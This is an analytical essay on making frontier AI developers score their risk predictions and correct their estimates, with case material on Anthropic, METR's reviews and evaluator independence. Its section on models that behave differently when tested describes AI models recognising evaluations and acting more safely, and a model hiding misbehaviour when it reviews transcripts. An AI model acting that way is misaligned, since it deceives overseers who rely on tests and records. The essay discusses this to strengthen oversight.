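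Anthropic could add scored predictions to the part of each risk report that reviews the previous one. Its board would have to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the policy is voluntary, so the company could later remove the requirement in the same way. A third possibility is for large developers to include predictions in the summaries they send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires them to summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but it doesn't require predictions.

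**An independent second estimate** uses another opinion in place of the missing record. Norway takes this approach for large public projects. Anthropic's external reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the risk report and have 30 days to comment on its reasoning and say where they disagree, but they don't have to produce their own estimate. If they were required to, they should write it down before seeing the company's, because people who start from someone else's number tend to adjust it too little.

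The rule would also have to specify what happens when the two estimates differ. If the developer says 0.5% and the reviewer says 2%, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 1%. Using the higher figure is more cautious and gives the developer no reason to lower its estimate below the reviewer's. But reviewers make mistakes too, and the highest of several honest estimates will usually be too high.

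Abaluck proposes that AI models make the second estimate. Several models from different sources would get read-only access to a company's code, training runs and research notes, and would publish only their forecasts. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. Abaluck finds that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. No one has tested whether inside information would close the gap, so Abaluck wants human superforecasters to add their own predictions until the models match them.

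The second estimate could start soonest of the four, because it requires access but not years of results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are already close to it. A percentile rule could follow as soon as developers stated their risks as numerical ranges. The multiplier would take longest, probably at least two years at 40 predictions per company per year, and it could safely correct only estimates similar to the ones scored. Developers would have to start filing predictions well before anyone used them to set a correction, because they can't reconstruct afterwards what they would have predicted.

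## How would such a requirement fail?

The best evidence on how a requirement on AI developers would fail comes from similar rules in project appraisal and banking. That evidence supports some failures much better than others:

| Support from other fields | Likely failures |
|---|---|
| Strong: it has happened | Estimators take credit for safeguards that don't fully work; decision-makers override the corrected figure; a good record comes from easier conditions; estimators choose a favourable comparison |
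| Partial: something similar has happened | Reviewers depend on the company they review; luck distorts a short record; readers trust the corrected number too much; developers lower their first estimates |
| Weak: mostly a prediction | Developers file easy predictions, report less candidly or replace numbers with words; models behave differently when tested |

### Credit for safeguards that don't fully work

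Developers account for their safeguards before stating the remaining risk, so they underestimate that risk if a safeguard works less well than they believe. Edinburgh's tram company made this mistake when it relied on contracts that left most of the design risk with the company. Anthropic made the same mistake when it rated biological risk without knowing that its filters had been off for contractors, a gap that The Next Web reported lasted eleven months.

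A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can matter more than how well the safeguard works. If filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check but run on only 95% of traffic, about 6% of dangerous requests get through instead of 1%. This assumes dangerous requests are equally common in filtered and unfiltered traffic. The share will be higher if attackers find the unfiltered route and move to it.

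A regulator could give credit for a safeguard only after an outsider has tested it in operation, on every way of accessing the model. The credit could expire after six months, because someone may change a setting after the test. This would slow releases, and letting outsiders probe every access route creates security risks. Developers might also neglect useful safeguards that are hard to test, since those would earn no credit.

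### Overriding the corrected figure

British ministers approved HS2 knowing that its expected benefits barely exceeded its costs. AI companies have a further reason to proceed despite a bad estimate, because a rival may build the same thing anyway.

Anthropic's policy allows for this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. The company may conclude that systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and still go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. Its risk report must then cover four more subjects:

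- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

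Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay as needed if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

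*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange about the change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company does far more to raise other developers' standards when it is at the frontier.

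The marginal argument, that one company adds little to the existing risk, can be true for every company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five similar developers together create a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. If one stopped, most of its customers would move to the others, so the risk would fall only to 1.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds just 0.1 percentage points, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 2%. Correcting their estimates upward doesn't answer the argument, because each developer still adds little compared with the rest.

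A rule could require an outside body to approve any exception and make each approval expire after a few months. But if the body refuses an exception and foreign rivals are exempt from the rule, a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. A single limit for all developers would remove most of the excuse for exceptions, but governments would have to agree on it.

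Companies may also disregard outside findings without giving a reason. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) covers 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

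A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the evaluation for it. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not having responded, so these figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything, and they would have the same difficulty with a corrected risk estimate.

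A Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, like those in industries such as transport and finance. A regulator could give developers 30 days to state what they had changed, or why they had changed nothing. Replying would take staff time, and a public reply about an unfixed weakness could help attackers, so some replies would have to stay confidential at first.

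### A good record from easier conditions

At the end of 2006, banks' models had an excellent five-year record, but over the next three years they had more than twice the expected number of breaches. An AI developer's record could become outdated in the same way, because it covers predictions about weaker models. The tests behind the record may also stop being useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Predicting those scores well shows little about how well a developer can judge its next model.

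The scoring body could give old predictions less weight, or reset a developer's correction to the industry average whenever its models cross a new capability threshold. Both changes discard scarce information. If each prediction loses half its weight every year, a developer that files 40 a year will never have a record equivalent to more than 80 new predictions. A reset also removes the reward for forecasting well just when the developer's estimates matter most.

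A short record is a problem even if models don't change, because luck has a large effect on it. If ten accurate developers each file 40 predictions at 5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one looks too optimistic in any given year. Basel's backtest also penalises some of banks' accurate risk models by chance. Pooling the developers' records reduces the effect of luck, but then careful companies are penalised for the errors of careless ones.

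### Choosing a favourable comparison

Edinburgh's planners used the Treasury's correction for standard civil engineering when they could have used the higher correction for difficult projects. AI developers would have a similar choice if they could decide which past predictions count as similar to a new prediction.

For example, suppose a developer gave a 5% chance to each of 40 bad results on capability tests and each of 20 safeguard failures. Two of the bad test results and four of the safeguard failures happened. The developer could reasonably argue for basing its correction on the test predictions, the safeguard predictions, or both. Using only the test predictions, which were accurate, leaves its odds unchanged. Using all 60 predictions multiplies the odds by 2.1, and using only the safeguard predictions multiplies them by 4.75.

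The scoring body could remove the temptation by setting the categories before anyone files a prediction. It would sometimes set them badly, particularly for new threats that fit no existing category, and the developer would have to use the flawed categories until the next revision.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

An outside reviewer could catch many of these failures, but it needs the developer's permission to see the evidence. A reviewer that expects to lose access for being too critical has a reason to soften its conclusions. This dependence is well documented in AI, but there is little documented evidence of how it affects reviewers' conclusions.

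METR has had the deepest access that Anthropic has described publicly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". For the first assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

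Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a September summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of the misalignment section or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The veto gave Anthropic more power than its own policy gives it in a formal external review, where reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct.

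In November, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

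That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, so METR's independence matters more.

Two critics deny that METR is independent. One of them, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, that about 35 people can't oversee a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also counts the free use of models as payment, and traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic through two intermediaries,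 but admits having no proof that the investors intended the money for METR.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a standard for independence written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard covers evaluators' current work for the company or a direct competitor, but not their past or upcoming jobs there. Bak-Coleman notes from METR's own disclosures that one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about recent ties as well as current ones, and *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard doesn't address the reviewer's hope of being invited back.

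METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it acknowledges using "significant free tokens", the units in which companies sell access to their models. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses those that remain. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It argues that evaluators need deep access because Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which could help attackers or competitors.

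METR's published work suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) found the evidence for the February rating of automated research inadequate, and in November METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said it had not crossed. But METR accepted the rating in both cases, and readers can't see any criticism that a reviewer decided to leave out.

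Evaluators would depend on a developer more directly if it paid them. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

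A levy on all developers could pay for reviews, with a public body choosing the reviewers. The levy would need a law or an agreement among competitors, and the public body would need enough expertise to choose well. Fixed terms of access would stop a company from removing a reviewer for being critical, but they would also force it to keep sharing secrets with a reviewer it no longer trusted. Asking evaluators to disclose past jobs and any current talks about a new one would take little effort. Banning everyone with recent ties would be harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

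### Trusting the corrected number too much

A number that a regulator has corrected looks more reliable than it is. Edinburgh's P90 allowance looked safe because the calculation was careful, but it covered only the risks the company had listed.

The developer's 0.5% estimate of catastrophic risk became 1.35% when the regulator multiplied the odds by 2.7, but the developer's record was compatible with anything from 0.4% to 3.4%. A minister who sees only "1.35%, corrected" may think the regulator has measured the risk.

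A clear rule needs a single number, but the evidence doesn't justify one. The regulator could publish the range, the developer's original figure and the main assumptions next to the corrected estimate. However, a range from 0.4% to 3.4% includes values on both sides of a 1% limit, so a developer that wanted to proceed could point to the lower end.

### Lowering the first estimate

That developer could get below the 1% limit by lowering its own estimate from 0.5% to 0.37%, a reduction of 26%. This is within the range found for German banks, whose risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. However, the banks were not reacting to a known multiplier, and researchers have only predicted that project sponsors lower their estimates to offset one.

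This evasion would be harder to detect in AI than in construction. A railway's final cost eventually reveals that the first estimate was too low, but a few years without a catastrophe would not reveal that a risk estimate was too low. Nobody would have to lie, because when an estimate depends on dozens of judgements, slightly more favourable answers to a few of them would lower it enough.

The regulator could require developers to file their method and inputs before it announces the year's multiplier, and to justify any later change. This would discourage changes made for convenience, but also honest improvements to the method. It would not fully work, because a developer can calculate its likely multiplier from its own record before filing.

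### Easy predictions

A developer can improve its record without improving its forecasts. Suppose it adds 60 events to the 40 it has already predicted, choosing ones that almost never happen and giving each a 5% chance. Five of the 100 events have now happened, exactly as forecast, so the correction disappears. Similarly, banks included fee income in their daily results, which hid some of their trading losses, though they may not have done so to pass the backtest.

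One remedy is to have outside forecasters answer the same questions. If they give the additional events a 0.5% chance, the padding is obvious, and the scoring body can compare the developer's forecasts with theirs. However, outsiders know less about unreleased models, so they may be wrong where the developer is right. The regulator could write the questions itself, but it would need staff who know which events a safety argument depends on, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

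### Less candour and fewer numbers

A correction based on past errors would penalise Anthropic for having published errors that nobody else had found. thezvi notes that the company's August report contained alarming information that it did not have to disclose. In a note summarised by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR acknowledges that disclosure requirements can encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

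The number of known failures also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts containing the fourth attack on a real system only while gathering material for METR. If the developer with the 2.7 multiplier had missed two of its five unwelcome events, its multiplier would be about 1.5 and its corrected risk would be 0.77% instead of 1.35%. It would then pass the 1% limit because it had searched less thoroughly.

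A scoring body could give self-reported errors half weight and specify how thoroughly developers must search for errors. The discount would make the correction too small for developers with many real failures. PulseAugur also mentions METR's suggestion of tiered disclosure, in which companies share sensitive findings with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This protects candour better than full publication, but the public learns less. There is little precedent for all this. Brinsa describes how the August report expressed less uncertainty about how far AI had sped up research than was acknowledged in private, but no correction was in force that could have caused the difference.

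Developers could also avoid having their estimates scored by giving fewer numbers, since nobody can show that a "moderate" risk was 2.7 times higher than stated. But they may have honest reasons to be vague. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards will be needed, so it now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of defining numbered safety levels in advance. It acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

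Treating every "low" as the top of a published range would encourage developers to give numbers, but they might invent some to satisfy the rule, and readers might mistake those for measurements.

### Models that behave differently when tested

An AI model may recognise a test and act more safely than it would in ordinary use. The developer could then predict every test result correctly, receive only a small correction, and still be wrong about the risk. Project appraisal offers no precedent for this problem, because a bridge performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. Anthropic says it can't guarantee meeting its own recommendations on misalignment, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

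Scoring bodies could rely more on predictions about ordinary use, such as the number of serious incidents after release. But the evidence arrives only once the model is in use, and someone has to examine users' conversations to collect it.

AI models may also do the work of examining records. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged, more than any human team could read. But if a model would hide misbehaviour, a similar model's count of incidents would tend to err in the same direction as the developer's estimate. Using another company's model would help, although Anthropic would have to show its internal records to a competitor's system.

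### When the correction is too large

A regulator could also correct too much. Applying the usual corrections for railways to the development banks' projects would have meant rejecting many that turned out well, and Canada's banks were overstating their risk before anyone corrected their estimates.

The harm from overcorrecting a risk estimate depends on how much the resulting delay costs and how much risk it removes. Suppose that holding a model back for six months costs its users $5 billion in lost benefits and gives the developer time to add safeguards that remove 60% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguards prevent $3 billion of expected damage if the risk is 0.5% and $8.1 billion if it is 1.35%, so the delay is worthwhile only at the higher risk. A regulator that applied the 2.7 multiplier to an accurate estimate of 0.5% would therefore impose a delay that did more harm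 than good. A catastrophe that threatened human survival would do far more damage, so even a large overcorrection might be justified to prevent it.

Developers are also more likely to ignore a correction that seems unreasonable. If the correction puts every new model over the limit, nobody can use it to tell which models are more dangerous, and managers will come to see exceptions as routine. A company can also drop a voluntary rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to act regardless of its rivals.

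The regulator could allow the multiplier to fall below 1 when a developer's record shows that it has been too pessimistic. That would be fair to cautious companies, but it would make easy predictions far more valuable to a developer, which could use them to lower its official risk estimate below its own. The Basel Committee avoided this problem by never letting the multiplier fall below its starting value, though this is less fair to cautious banks.
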